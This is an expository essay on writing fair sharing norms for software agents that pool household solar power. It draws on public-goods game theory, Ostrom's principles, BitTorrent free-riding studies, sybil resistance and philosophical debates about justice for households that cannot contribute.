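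The agent also did better than tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and extortion strategies in nearly every version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tried. A single preference that applies everywhere also has a practical advantage. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that one sophisticated strategy can be less complex overall than a separate simple rule for every kind of interaction.

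As a norm for the pool, it has two weaknesses. First, the agent cares only about agents of its own type. If E keeps helping C, which everyone knows to be selfish, the others will conclude that E is an altruist and stop valuing its payoff. They might still take what E offers, much as the stricter reciprocators in Danielson's hierarchies did. Second, the possible motives come from a list. In the simulations the list covered every type present, but real households could install software with motives not on it.

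Eckhart Arnold argues that simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma reveal much less about how cooperation evolves in reality than their popularity suggests. His objection is weaker when simulations are used to test how a written rule behaves under stated conditions. One simulated feud between two houses is enough to show that tit-for-tat cannot correct mistakes. But beating a dozen rival programs is weak evidence that a rule will do well against untried software. Kasberger and Martin found that algorithms tend to play different strategies from humans in the repeated game, so a rule that suits human partners may need retesting with software.

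### Terms the norm has to define

The phrase "return the favour" does not specify how much B owes E. If an evening unit is worth twice as much as a noon unit, returning ten units at noon would repay only half the debt. If the norm measures sacrifice instead, B owes 15 units, half of its capacity, because E gave up half of its own capacity of 20. Aristotle's requirement of a proportionate return is compatible with either measure.

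The households also have to decide how far back to look. Tit-for-tat uses only the last round, but a household cannot tell an extortioner from a house with a faulty link on the basis of one round. Against a partner that always helps, the extortionate strategy described above refuses between three and four times in ten rounds. A norm that allowed at most two unprovoked refusals in any ten rounds would usually catch it, while an honest house whose link fails 1% of the time would exceed the limit in about one ten-round period in 9,000. With a longer record, a house that has reformed is penalized for its old refusals for longer.

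The rate of forgiveness should be a formula, because the highest safe rate changes with the payoffs. If the temptation to refuse rises from 2 to 2.5 in winter and nothing else changes, that rate falls from one third to one sixth. Random forgiveness is also hard to reconcile with the requirement to treat like cases alike, since two houses with identical records may get different treatment. Forgiving exactly every third refusal would remove the randomness. With a temptation of 2, a house that refused on three separate occasions would gain 6 and lose 6, so the schedule is no easier to exploit on average than random forgiveness. But a house that had already suffered two genuine faults could deliberately refuse the next time without penalty.

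Finally, the norm must specify who judges. If every household judges for itself, no one can corrupt the whole system, but the households' opinions diverge. A common log keeps their opinions consistent, but any error in it affects every household. When E's meter shows ten units sent and B's shows none received, the norm must specify who decides which meter to believe, and whether refusals based on the wrong reading still count against the households that made them.

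## Stopping free riders from exploiting the norm

Even if every meter is accurate, a household may do better by breaking a norm than by keeping it. Under equal shares, C ends a round with 54 units if it withholds and 31.2 if it contributes, because each unit it contributes grows to 1.2 units, of which C gets back only a fifth, or 0.24 units.

The other households have the same incentive. If A also holds back, the pool falls to 60 units and A ends with 62 instead of 24. B would then do better to keep its 30 units. That would leave E as the only contributor, and because the 20% gain requires at least two contributors, E would get back 4 of its 20 units.

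Economists call this a linear public good game. With *n* players, the payoff is

payoff of *i* = (*a* ÷ *n*) × total contributions + *b* × what *i* keeps

where *a* is what a contributed unit is worth to the group and *b* is what a withheld unit is worth to its owner. As Pitt and colleagues explain, a selfish player contributes nothing when *a* ÷ *n* is less than *b*. The group as a whole still does best if everyone contributes, as long as *a* is greater than *b*. In the pool, *a* ÷ *n* is 0.24, *b* is 1 and *a* is 1.2.

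Dividing the pool by contribution removes the temptation to withhold, since C gets 36 units by contributing and keeps only 30 by withholding, but it leaves D with nothing. The households could divide part of the pool equally and the rest by contribution, but C gains by contributing only while the equal part is below about 21% of the pool, or 25 of the 120 units. At that limit, D would receive 5 units. Giving D more would require some form of enforcement.

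### Hidden ability and inflated need

When the pool rewards compliance, A, B, D and E each get 30 units for delivering their full capacity, which is zero for D. If A declares a capacity of 30 instead of 50 and delivers all 30, the log still shows it as fully compliant. The pool shrinks to 96 units and each of the four shares falls to 24, but A ends with 44 units, its share plus the 20 it hid.

C could use the same trick by declaring a capacity of 1 and delivering that unit. It would then qualify for a share and end with about 53 units. If it openly withholds everything, it gets no share and ends with 30.

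Need is just as easy to misreport. Under division by need, C can claim to need 60 units instead of 30 and raise its share from 24 to 40, while D's share falls from 32 to 26.7. A rationing rule limits the harm by offering everyone an equal share and dividing whatever a member does not want among the others. With honest demands, E takes 20 units and the other four get 25 each. C would still get 25 if it demanded 60, because its honest demand already exceeds that share. E could gain 4 units by exaggerating, but it does not need them.

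### Monitoring and what it costs

Elinor Ostrom, co-author of the institutional grammar, studied communities that shared resources such as forests and irrigation systems, some of them for generations. She drew eight design principles from the ones that lasted. The fourth, as Pitt and Diaconescu summarise it in *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources*, is that the members, or agencies they appoint, should monitor compliance. Field research across six countries suggests that this helps. Community monitoring significantly reduced people's use of common resources, according to EGAP's summary of the research, *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*.

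Monitoring uses up software agents' resources too. A sensor network that uses battery power to check its members has less left for sensing. The linear public good game leaves this out and assumes that nobody takes more than their share. Pitt and colleagues therefore designed a variant called LPG′ ("LPG-prime"), in which each agent goes through six steps in every round.

| Step | Rule | What a monitor can check |
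|---|---|---|
| Determine what it has available, *g* | None | Nothing without disclosure or an audit |
| Determine what it needs, *q* | None | Nothing without disclosure or an audit |
| Demand an amount, *d* | No more than *q* | The demand, but not the need |
| Provide an amount, *p* | All of *g* | The provision, but not what was available |
| Receive an allocation, *r* | The head of the group sets it | The allocation |
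| Appropriate an amount, *r′* | No more than *r* | Both figures, at a cost |

At the end of the round, the agent has *r′* + (*g* − *p*), what it took from the pool plus what it held back. *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024) describes a version in which a unit the agent needs is worth more to it than a surplus unit, and each missing unit carries a penalty. Every agent needs more than it can generate, so they all depend on the pool and have a reason to cheat.

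The head of the group adjusts the monitoring as the game goes on. An agent that finds less in the pool than its allocation can report a violation, and the head may then order more checks per round. After enough rounds without a report, the head may order fewer. The resources used for the checks come out of the pool before the head divides it.

This feedback can get out of control. Suppose each check uses 4 units of the households' pool and every report adds five checks a round. Six reports would then commit all 120 units to checking. Something similar happened in simulations first reported in *Provision and Appropriation of Common-Pool Resources without Full Disclosure* (Pitt and Schaumeier, 2012). If agents cheated often enough and nothing capped the number of checks, monitoring used up the whole pool. The best cap depended on how the agents behaved, and in some groups tolerating a little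 cheating would have taken less from the pool than catching it.

### Graduated sanctions

Ostrom's fifth principle is that sanctions should be graduated, so that the punishment is proportional to the seriousness of the offence. One measure of seriousness is the amount withheld. Under equal shares, a household gains 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 units for each unit it withholds, so a fine above 0.76 per unit removes the gain if the manager always catches it. If the manager catches it only half the time, the fine has to be twice as high. In general, with *p* as the probability of detection,

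fine per unit withheld > (*b* − *a* ÷ *n*) ÷ *p*

Heavier sanctions can replace some monitoring. When A hides 20 units of capacity, it gains 14 units compared with being honest. If the only sanction is losing its share of 24, the manager has to inspect A in more than 58% of rounds to deter it. If the manager can also confiscate the hidden 20 units, inspecting A in 32% of rounds is enough.

Severe sanctions are dangerous when inspectors make mistakes. Suppose the manager inspects every house in every round and wrongly finds hidden capacity in 5% of honest ones. If the norm expels a house on the first finding, a given honest house has a 40% chance of being expelled within ten rounds. If the norm waits for a third finding, the chance is about 1%. A house that hides capacity every round would still reach its third finding quickly. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* reports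 that successful human commons also use graduated punishments, ranging from a temporary loss of privileges to banishment for major offences.

Pitt and colleagues found that stronger sanctions were not necessarily better in a group that mostly complied. They concluded that excessive monitoring and over-strict sanctions can wreck a self-organising system as easily as cheating can. One reason may be that the proportion of sanctions falling on innocent members rises as the group becomes more honest. If one house in a hundred cheats and inspectors wrongly accuse 5% of the other 99, they will accuse about five honest houses for every guilty one.

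Graduated sanctions also have a drawback, because they punish a cheat's first offences only lightly. They suit a pool whose members stay for a long time and cannot shed their records.

### Exclusion and choice of partners

Exclusion deters only members that gain from belonging. Under the norm that gives an equal share for full effort, A contributes 50 units and gets back 30, so it would be 20 units better off outside. B would lose nothing by leaving, E would lose 10 units and D would lose 30. The threat of exclusion is therefore strongest against the two weakest members. In LPG′, the threat is more even across members because no agent can meet its own needs.

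Pitt and colleagues tested exclusion in an earlier simulation with several clusters of agents. Each agent had to contribute at least its cluster's average contribution from the previous round. A monitor could expel violators at its own discretion or after a vote by a jury of members. Even when agents started with only a 20% probability of complying, clusters eventually formed in which nearly everyone complied.

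That result is partly due to the agents' design, which made them more likely to comply whenever most of their cluster had just done so. The rule would also be harsh in the households' pool. The average contribution is now 20 units, so E barely complies and D does not. If C contributed its 30 units, the average would rise to 26, and E would be in breach the next round although it gives everything it has.

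Partner choice is easy to run because it needs no verdict or formal expulsion. Each household deals with the partners that treat it well and leaves the rest. In LPG′, an agent whose allocations fall short of its demands becomes dissatisfied, and after several bad rounds it leaves for good. But partner choice protects D no better than exclusion does, because nobody looking for a productive partner would choose a household with nothing to offer.

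### BitTorrent

The file-sharing system BitTorrent has applied a norm of reciprocity and partner choice among very large numbers of machines. It splits a file into small blocks, and the machines downloading the file, called peers, exchange blocks with each other. Peers with the complete file, called seeds, give blocks away.

Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, describe how a peer decides whom to serve. It divides its upload capacity equally among a limited number of slots. Every ten seconds, it gives most of the slots to the peers that have recently sent it data fastest. The official program reserves two further slots for peers picked at random, and changes them every 30 seconds. These free trials let newcomers obtain their first blocks and help each peer discover better partners. As a norm, the scheme has two rules:

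```
must_serve(X,Y,R+1) :- among_fastest(Y,X,R).
must_serve(X,Y,R+1) :- on_trial(Y,X,R+1).
```

The official program's formula gives a peer that can upload 128 kilobytes a second eight slots of 16 kilobytes a second each. Two are free trials, so a quarter of the peer's capacity goes to peers that have given it nothing.

The first rule rewards a peer's rank, so sending much more than the others earns nothing extra. Piatek and colleagues used measurements of about 300,000 internet addresses in April 2006 to estimate that a peer sending 100 kilobytes a second to each partner could cut its rate to 15 and lose only 1% of its chance of getting data in return. Cutting the rate from 15 to 10 would reduce that chance by about 40%.

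BitTyrant is a program designed to exploit this. It estimates how much it must send each partner to get something back, and how much it will then receive. It first serves the partners with the highest ratio of data received to data sent. It sends a partner 10% less after three rounds of reciprocation, and 20% more if the partner stops reciprocating. In 114 real groups of peers, BitTyrant downloaded files a median of 1.72 times as fast as the most popular ordinary program, and a quarter of its downloads were at least twice as fast.

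Carra, Michiardi and Neglia, in *Unveiling BitTyrant*, found that the gain came more from the larger number of connections BitTyrant opens than from its careful control of uploads. Extra connections alone can help because they bring more free trials. If each peer knows 80 others and serves two of them at random, a peer connected to 80 others can expect two free trials at any time, while one connected to 400 can expect ten.

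Slow peers depend on the unrewarded uploads of fast peers, which Piatek and colleagues compare to a progressive tax. In a test with 350 machines, they limited each fast peer's contribution to the point where uploading more would bring that peer little benefit. The average download time for a slow peer rose from 314 to 733 seconds. Selfish behaviour can therefore do the most harm to those with the least to give, even when everybody follows the letter of a reciprocity norm.

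The BitTorrent client BitThief went further and uploaded nothing. *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*, by Locher, Moore and colleagues, showed that it could still download entire files, even without help from seeds. *On Thieves and Terrorists in Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Schmid, 2007) explains that BitThief opened as many connections as possible and kept asking for the addresses of more peers. It also joined communities that ban members who upload too little but rely on members to report their own uploads. BitThief claimed to have uploaded 1.4 times as much as it had downloaded, and its downloads became four times as fast. It did poorly when there was one fast seed, because the other peers were busy trading with each other and had only trial slots to spare.

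There are remedies for both programs. Two peers can swap block for block, so that neither sends less than it receives, and BitTyrant itself does this with other copies of BitTyrant. For peers that upload nothing, *LeechLock* describes a system that identified selfish peers with 100% accuracy in its tests and locked them out after they had downloaded a small amount. But someone still has to give newcomers their first blocks, which Schmid calls "venture capital", and any peer that can pass for a newcomer can get these blocks too.

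### Fresh identities

One popular BitTorrent program gave fewer free trials to peers that had taken more than they gave. Piatek and colleagues point out that a peer could erase its debts by disconnecting and returning with a new identifier. The program could prevent this by recording peers' IP addresses.

In many open systems, anyone can abandon a bad reputation by freely taking a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment from established members until they have earned a reputation.

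Suppose the households divide the pool equally and permanently deny a share to any member caught withholding, but C can rejoin the next round under a new name. If newcomers get a full share at once, C can withhold every time and have 54 units a round. If newcomers owe dues, meaning they must contribute for one round without receiving a share, C alternates between nothing and 54 units. That averages 27 units a round, less than the 31.2 C would get by staying honest.

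An honest newcomer with the same capacity contributes the same dues. By joining, it gives up the 30 units it could have kept that round. Afterwards it gains only 1.2 units a round over staying out, so it takes 25 rounds to recover the 30 units.

Welcoming newcomers and punishing only those that misbehave would be fairer, but there is a limit to how well it can work. Friedman and Resnick modelled many players who meet at random, live for a limited time, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. They proved that no equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour, in this model can sustain significantly more cooperation than paying dues does.

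One way around the limit is to make names harder to replace. Lecture slides on the paper, *Cheap Pseudonyms*, list payments for identifiers and commitments to an identifier. To deter C, a payment would have to exceed the 22.8 units C gains from one round of withholding. E, which delivers only 20 units a round, could not pay this in a single round, and D could not pay it at all. Under a commitment, each member gets one name that it cannot replace. This burdens honest newcomers much less, but everyone has to trust the issuer not to give anyone two names.

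### Multiple identities

A cheat can also use several names at once. If C registers three extra households under equal shares, the pool has eight apparent members and each receives 15 units. C collects four shares and ends with 90 units, including the 30 it kept. Under division by contribution, C would gain nothing from the extra names, because contributing 30 units earns 36 however many names it uses.

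The Shapley value is slightly vulnerable to participants who register under more than one name. If E registers as two households that contribute 10 units each, and the calculation treats them as separate contributors, they receive 13 units each, or 26 in total. Under one name, E would receive 25.3.

Computer scientists call the invented members sybils. They are especially damaging to reputation systems because they can vouch for each other. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation rule is safe from them. As Jonathan Traupman explains, a rule is symmetric if reputations do not change when members swap names, so a member's reputation depends only on the pattern of dealings and reports.

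In the pool, C could exploit a symmetric rule by inventing a copy of each of the other four households and giving the copies records that exactly mirror the real ones. On record, the false A has then helped the false B as often as A has helped B, and the two groups have identical histories with C. The rule must therefore give the false A the same reputation as A. C now controls a member with an excellent reputation and can use it to collect help.

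Asymmetric rules can do better, because they measure reputation from the viewpoint of a particular member. Traupman mentions a scheme by Feldman and colleagues based on maximum flow, the largest amount that can pass through a network from one point to another. Suppose A has received 15 units from E, E has received 10 from C, and nobody else has received anything from C or its copies. Then at most 10 units of credit can flow from C and its copies to A, however many copies C invents. But an honest newcomer also has no credit with A until it has helped somebody whom A already trusts, directly or through others.

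Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, later proposed stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for resisting the more profitable sybil attacks. Strict rules can also prevent a system from starting. Stokkink formalised systems in which every member's reputation starts at zero, rises when the member works for others and falls when the member uses their work. In a completely attack-proof version where agents act one step at a time, no one can do any work. Real systems have to relax the rules, for example by trusting a few well-known members from the start.

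Simpler defences burden different people. BitTorrent programs often refuse a second connection from the same internet address, which also turns away honest users who share one. Websites may require new users to solve a puzzle that only humans can solve, but this does not work in a pool whose legitimate members are programs. The five households have an easier problem because each has a physical cable that C would find hard to duplicate.

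### Leaving punishment to others

Someone has to impose the sanctions. If C starts contributing under equal shares, each of the other four households gains 7.2 units a round, as its share rises from 24 to 31.2. Suppose keeping C contributing takes 2 units a round. Any of the four would gain by supplying these units alone, but each would rather that another did. If it takes 10 units, none of them will supply them alone, although the four together gain 28.8. Agents that benefit from sanctions but leave others to impose them are second-order free riders.

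The case for spending those 10 units rests more on justice than on output. C's contribution raises the five households' combined total by only 6 units, and the rest of the others' gain comes from what C would have kept.

The usual solution is to appoint a manager and take the resources for enforcement from the pool before dividing it, as in LPG′, so that no household can refuse to contribute. The manager may neglect the job, so the norm needs a further "or else" for the manager. Someone must also punish those who fail to replace a negligent manager, and this chain of duties could in theory continue forever. It can be short in practice if the last duty is easy to check. For example, any member can look in a shared log to see whether the manager withheld C's share.

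Sanctions that take nothing from the punisher avoid much of the difficulty. A BitTorrent peer that drops a slow partner can give the slot to a faster one, so it gains by punishing. A household that refuses to help C saves the power it would have sent. The norm only has to ensure that refusing does not damage the household's own standing.

### False accusations

Once the pool has sanctions, its members can profit from getting an innocent member punished. Under equal shares, expelling D would raise everyone else's share from 24 to 30 units. Expelling E would gain them nothing, because the pool would shrink to 96 units and the four remaining members would still get 24 each. A dishonest accuser therefore gains most by accusing the member that contributes least.

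A jury does not solve this, because all four of D's possible jurors would gain 6 units a round by voting to expel it. Pitt and colleagues cite two old principles of natural justice: hear the other side, and let no one judge their own case. The households could ask someone outside the pool to decide, or they could set D's share aside for a few rounds after an expulsion so that no juror profits immediately. Ostrom's sixth principle is that disputes should be quick and cheap to resolve, which matters here because D cannot wait long for power.

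LPG′ also limits accusations by giving an agent the power to report a violation only if it collected less than its allocation, so suspicion alone is not enough. Pitt and colleagues assume that the system can verify the reported amount without using any resources. A report establishes only that somebody took too much, so the head must still find out who. One drawback is that an agent that saw a violation but lost nothing cannot report it.

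The table lists the signs that each kind of exploitation leaves in the records and how a norm can be designed to counter it. These signs don't prove exploitation, because a faulty panel produces the same readings as a hidden one.

| Exploit | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a contribution | No transfer from a member with known capacity | Loss of share, or a fine for each unit withheld |
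| Hiding capacity | Output well below that of similar houses | Random inspections; rewards for units delivered |
| Inflating need | Demands far above past use | Rationing; comparison with metered use |
| Taking more than the allocation | Other members find the pool short | Capped monitoring and graduated sanctions |
| Sending only enough to keep a partner | Transfers that shrink until the partner stops returning them | Exchange of equal amounts in small steps |
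| Living on free trials | Many connections and no uploads | Lockout after a small debt |
| Returning under a new name | A newcomer arrives just after a member was sanctioned | Dues, a payment or an irreplaceable name |
| Using several names | Members that deal almost entirely with each other | Shares by contribution; credit only through trusted partners |
| Leaving punishment to others | Recorded violations without sanctions | A manager paid from the pool, with a duty to act |
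| Accusing the innocent | An accuser that gains from the verdict and has no meter reading to support it | A hearing before someone with no stake in the result |

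## Providing for those who cannot contribute

The measures that stop C from free riding can easily apply to D too, because the two households' transfer logs look the same. The effort score, contribution divided by capacity, is meant to distinguish them. It is 1 for A, B and E and 0 for C, but it is undefined for D, whose contribution and capacity are both zero.

Depending on the programming language, the manager's software will either stop with an error or produce a special value called NaN, "not a number". Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so a program that adds up the five scores will fail to compute a share for anybody. Comparisons cause a less obvious problem, because "NaN is at least one half" and "NaN is below one half" are both false. As a result, two rules that are equivalent for ordinary numbers treat D differently. D gets nothing if the rule is to pay households that score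 at least one half, but it gets its share if the rule is to pay every household except those that score below one half.

Somebody therefore has to choose a score for D.

| D's score | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.75, the average of the others | 32 | 32 | 0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

There is no mathematical reason to prefer any of these, because however small a household's capacity, it scores 1 if it delivers everything it can and 0 if it delivers nothing. Using the average, a common way to fill in missing data, makes D's share depend on how C behaves. If D had one small panel and delivered the single unit it produced, D would score 1 and receive 30.3 units. If the panel then broke, a score of 0 would reduce D's share to nothing, although D was as willing to contribute as before.

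The programmer could avoid the division by measuring each household's shortfall, which is its capacity minus its contribution. C's shortfall is 30 and everyone else's is 0, so a rule that gives a share to every household without a shortfall gives 30 units to D and never produces an error. But the result is the same as giving D a score of 1, so the programmer has still decided that D does its part.

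### The vulnerability objection

Philosophers have debated whether someone like D has any claim of justice. The debate centres on theories of justice as mutual advantage, which define justice as the rules that self-interested agents would agree to because each of them gains. A, B and E produce 120 units with or without D. Admitting D means dividing the same total among more households, so they have no selfish reason to do it, and on such a theory they owe D nothing as a matter of justice. According to the vulnerability objection, this result shows that the theory is wrong. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, describes the common intuition that if justice requires anything, it requires that nobody starve because they are ill or disabled.

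Hume described the problem in one of his *Enquiries* by imagining rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak to resist or to make humans feel their resentment. He thought humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would not "lie under any restraint of justice with regard to them". Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, notes that the example made Hume uncomfortable, because European settlers had been tempted to see the native peoples of the Americas in this way.

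David Gauthier, whose 1986 moral theory is based on mutual advantage, admitted that animals, the unborn and people disabled from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". This did not persuade him to give up the theory. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, quotes his advice to trust theory rather than intuition.

Allen Buchanan called this kind of theory "justice as self-interested reciprocity" and criticised it for leaving out people who cannot contribute. Martha Nussbaum extended the criticism to Rawls, whose theory assumes that all citizens cooperate fully throughout their lives. Eva Kittay also criticised Rawls's treatment of dependency. In *Thinking about justice*, Rippon, Zala and colleagues place her in the ethics of care, a feminist tradition that emphasises the responsibilities of family and other close relationships.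 Someone who starts from those responsibilities would write the rule for D along with the rules for contributors, instead of adding it later as an exception.

The objection can also apply to households that do contribute. Eriksson points out that vulnerability is a matter of degree, and that what matters is whether including someone raises or lowers what the others get. If A and B formed a pool alone, the 20% gain would raise their 80 units to 96, or 48 each under equal division. If E joined, each of the three would get 40. Equal division therefore gives A and B the same selfish reason to leave out E as to leave out D. Under division by contribution, including E would not reduce their shares.

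### Grounds for giving D a share

One answer is that justice does not depend on what someone produces. Lister (2010) explains in *Justice and Reciprocity* that Rawls held we owe justice to anyone capable of a sense of justice, even if they make no net contribution. Nussbaum objects that this still seems to exclude people with severe mental impairments, some of whom are capable of complex forms of reciprocity, though Rawls called the capacity sufficient for being owed justice, not necessary. The pool can avoid part of this dispute by treating the people in the household as the claimants, because nobody has to decide whether D's software has a sense of justice.

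Sugden gives a different answer, based on Hume's distinction between justice and humanity. A duty of humanity can be as strict as a duty of justice. In Hume's Britain, for example, the law required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants with money from a local property tax. Hume distinguishes the two kinds of duty by the feelings that give rise to them, and Sugden doubts that it matters which name we use.

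Whether a duty is called aid or justice can matter to a programmer, though, because the two kinds of duty may prescribe different amounts. Lister observes that a duty of aid requires something specific, such as saving a person from starving, while distributive justice concerns how people's shares compare. Suppose D needs 15 units to keep its pipes from freezing. A duty of aid gives D 15 units whether the pool holds 120 or 240. A norm that gives equal shares to everyone who does their part raises D's share from 30 units to 60 when the pool doubles.

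Lister himself thinks that what reciprocity requires of people depends on their ability. In his view, the point of sharing fairly is to create a relationship in which people recognise each other as equals. C damages that relationship by refusing to contribute. D shows no disrespect to anyone, because it is unable to contribute, so the others need only a reasonable assurance that it would if it could. The political theorist Stuart White has defended a similar principle, that people owe a contribution in proportion to their ability. On this view D has the same kind of claim as A, which supports a score of 1.

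Lister accepts that beings wholly incapable of mutual recognition have claims of humanity but not of justice. He also denies that justice requires spending everything on ever smaller improvements for the worst-off person.

A more self-interested reason to help D is insurance. Any household's panels might fail, so A could support a rule that helps households like D because A might need that help next year. Ronald Dworkin used hypothetical insurance to decide how much help people should get, asking how much cover they would have bought against disability. Actual insurance does not help D if D never had any capacity, because nobody can insure against something that has already happened. In that case, the argument has to rest on what the households would have agreed to before they knew who would have panels.

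### The provider-recipient game

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), Peter Vanderschraaf argued that a theory of mutual advantage does not have to reserve its benefits for contributors. He set out to show that self-interested agents can maintain a norm that protects people who cannot contribute. Eriksson describes the model in Vanderschraaf's later book, *Strategic Justice* (2019).

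In each round, members meet in pairs and are randomly assigned roles, so their roles change over time. A provider has a good to divide. If its partner is an active recipient, the provider makes an offer, which the partner can accept or reject. Rejecting the offer destroys the whole good. An inactive partner can do nothing, so the provider decides how much to give.

The norm relies on standing, but here each member has a single record that covers its dealings with everybody:

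```
must_offer_half(X,Y,R)    :- provider(X,Y,R), not guilty(Y,R).
must_offer_nothing(X,Y,R) :- provider(X,Y,R), guilty(Y,R).
must_accept(Y,X,R) :- provider(X,Y,R), active(Y,R), not guilty(X,R).
must_reject(Y,X,R) :- provider(X,Y,R), active(Y,R), guilty(X,R).
guilty(X,R+1) :- must_offer_half(X,Y,R), offered_less(X,Y,R).
guilty(X,R+1) :- guilty(X,R), round(R).
```

Here `provider(X,Y,R)` means that X has a good to divide with Y in round R. Only a provider can become guilty, so a member that never has anything to divide stays innocent. The last line makes guilt permanent, but in Sugden's related model a member that has lost its good standing can regain it by contributing.

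A small example shows why self-interested members might keep this norm. Suppose the good is 100 units of power, and a household's benefit is the square root of the units it receives, because the first few units matter most. The whole good is worth 10 points and half of it 7.07. Each household is a provider in 50% of rounds, an active recipient in 30% and an inactive recipient in 20%, so 40% of a provider's partners are inactive.

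| Norm | As provider | As active recipient | As inactive recipient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers keep everything | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Providers share with active partners only | 8.24 | 7.07 | 0 | 6.24 |
| Providers share with everyone | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |

Every household does best under the last norm, because it gives up less as a provider than it gains when it is inactive. But a provider would do better still by keeping everything while everyone else shared. The norm therefore has to be a Nash equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) defines as a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

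Suppose a provider keeps all 100 units when it meets an innocent inactive partner. It gains 2.93 points in that round. Afterwards it gets nothing as a recipient, and active partners reject its offers. It can profit only as a provider with an inactive partner, which happens in 20% of rounds, so its average falls from 7.07 points to 2. If *w* is the probability that another round will follow, the expected number of further rounds is *w* ÷ (1 − *w*). Sharing therefore pays if

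2.93 < 5.07 × *w* ÷ (1 − *w*), which means *w* > 0.37

The rules as Eriksson describes them leave one weakness. If a guilty provider offers half, an active recipient must reject the offer and lose 7.07 points, yet nothing happens to it if it accepts. While everyone keeps the norm nobody is guilty, so the case never arises. But a household that expects others to accept its offers anyway has less to fear from becoming guilty. One more rule would fix this:

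```
guilty(Y,R+1) :- must_reject(Y,X,R), accepted(Y,X,R).
```

Rejecting the offer then pays if the probability of another round is above 0.58.

### When everyone knows who will never contribute

In this example, every household that helps an inactive partner will itself be inactive one day, but D will never be a provider. Eriksson argues that if members can identify the permanently inactive, they do better by excluding them and sharing with everyone else. If a tenth of a provider's partners are permanently inactive, each of the other households gains about 0.15 points a round by keeping the whole good when it meets them. Only the permanently inactive lose, and they cannot retaliate.

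Vanderschraaf did consider unequal cases. One is a household whose partners are always inactive when it is the provider. If such a household provides whenever it is not itself inactive, and is inactive for a fraction *p* of the time, then with the square-root benefits above sharing is worthwhile for it if

7.07 × *p* > 2.93 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.293

This matches the figure of 0.2929 that Eriksson reports from his book. She replies that the crucial question is how the others treat a member whose *p* approaches 1.

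A norm that excludes D could be just as stable as one that includes it. According to the encyclopedia, potentially any norm can become stable when enough individuals are willing to punish violations. The game therefore shows that the households could maintain a norm that protects D, but it gives them no selfish reason to choose that norm over one that doesn't. Eriksson concludes that Vanderschraaf, who criticises Gauthier for building moral assumptions into his theory, brings in a moral premise himself by requiring contributions only from those who can make them. The five households don't have this problem, because they can adopt a moral premise openly.

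Defenders of mutual advantage could reply that people like D contribute after all. A person who cannot climb stairs may be able to work in a building with ramps, and D might provide space for the joint battery. Others suggest counting obedience to the law as a contribution, so that D would earn its share by not tapping its neighbours' cables. Eriksson answers that selfish agents would pay for ramps only if the benefit to them exceeded the cost, and would reward obedience only in proportion to the damage someone could do by disobeying. Each suggestion therefore covers only some people.

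She suggests that people nevertheless feel they should share with everyone because, during human evolution, working out who was permanently vulnerable and who was only temporarily ill may have taken more attention than it was worth. This explanation would not apply to the pool, where a register of capacities identifies D at once. The households could restore some of the uncertainty by letting members see only that D has an excuse this round and letting only the manager see how long it will last. D's neighbours might still guess how long it will last from the bare roof.

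Another criticism is that Vanderschraaf's proof is correct but does not answer the objection. Justice requires equal basic concern for the vulnerable and everyone else in all relevant situations, but the game shows only that mutual advantage can produce such concern in some of them.

Van Schoelandt defends mutual-advantage theory by separating three complaints: that it cannot protect the vulnerable, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it probably will not protect them. A single example, such as Vanderschraaf's game, answers the first. He concedes that the theory offers no guarantee, so its defenders have to argue that a guarantee is too much to demand of a conception of justice. The third complaint calls for research into the conditions that make inclusion more or less likely. This is a reasonable defence of a theory meant to explain justice, but it gives D little security.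 The households can give D more by writing D's share into the norm and requiring D's consent to any change that removes it.

Whether people who cannot contribute are included depends partly on how many of them there are. Sugden's model is based on a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, in which workers held a collection for a colleague who was too sick to work. He shows that the practice can also cover people who are never able to pay, provided there are not too many of them.

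Suppose there are 20 workers, one of whom is sick each week, and a coin is worth twice as much to a sick worker as to a healthy one. If *k* of the 20 can never pay, an able worker pays one coin in 19 weeks out of 20 and receives 19 − *k* coins in the remaining week. An able worker is better off than with no collections if 2 × (19 − *k*) > 19, so able workers still benefit when up to nine of the 20 never pay.

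Sugden agrees with Eriksson that selfish workers would not have made this bargain with someone who could never contribute, but he thinks that once the practice existed, it would be a small step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can".

### Telling "cannot" from "will not"

"If they can" is the hard part to program. D might be able to deliver five units by running a petrol generator at ruinous expense, and E could always deliver its full 20 units by switching off the ventilator. Few people would say that either household is refusing to contribute. A workable definition therefore needs a limit on how much a household must sacrifice, for example:

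*A household is unable to deliver a unit if doing so would cut off equipment that someone's health depends on, or cost more than twice the unit's market price, and if the household did not create the incapacity to avoid contributing.*

The final condition covers a household that unplugs its panels, but a program cannot observe why it did so. It can record that C unplugged its panels an hour before each of the last six rounds and reconnected them afterwards, and treat that pattern as evidence of intent. Neglect is harder to handle. If B's panels fail because its owners never cleaned them, B would have no excuse under a strict norm, and any children in the house would lose their heating because of their parents' neglect.

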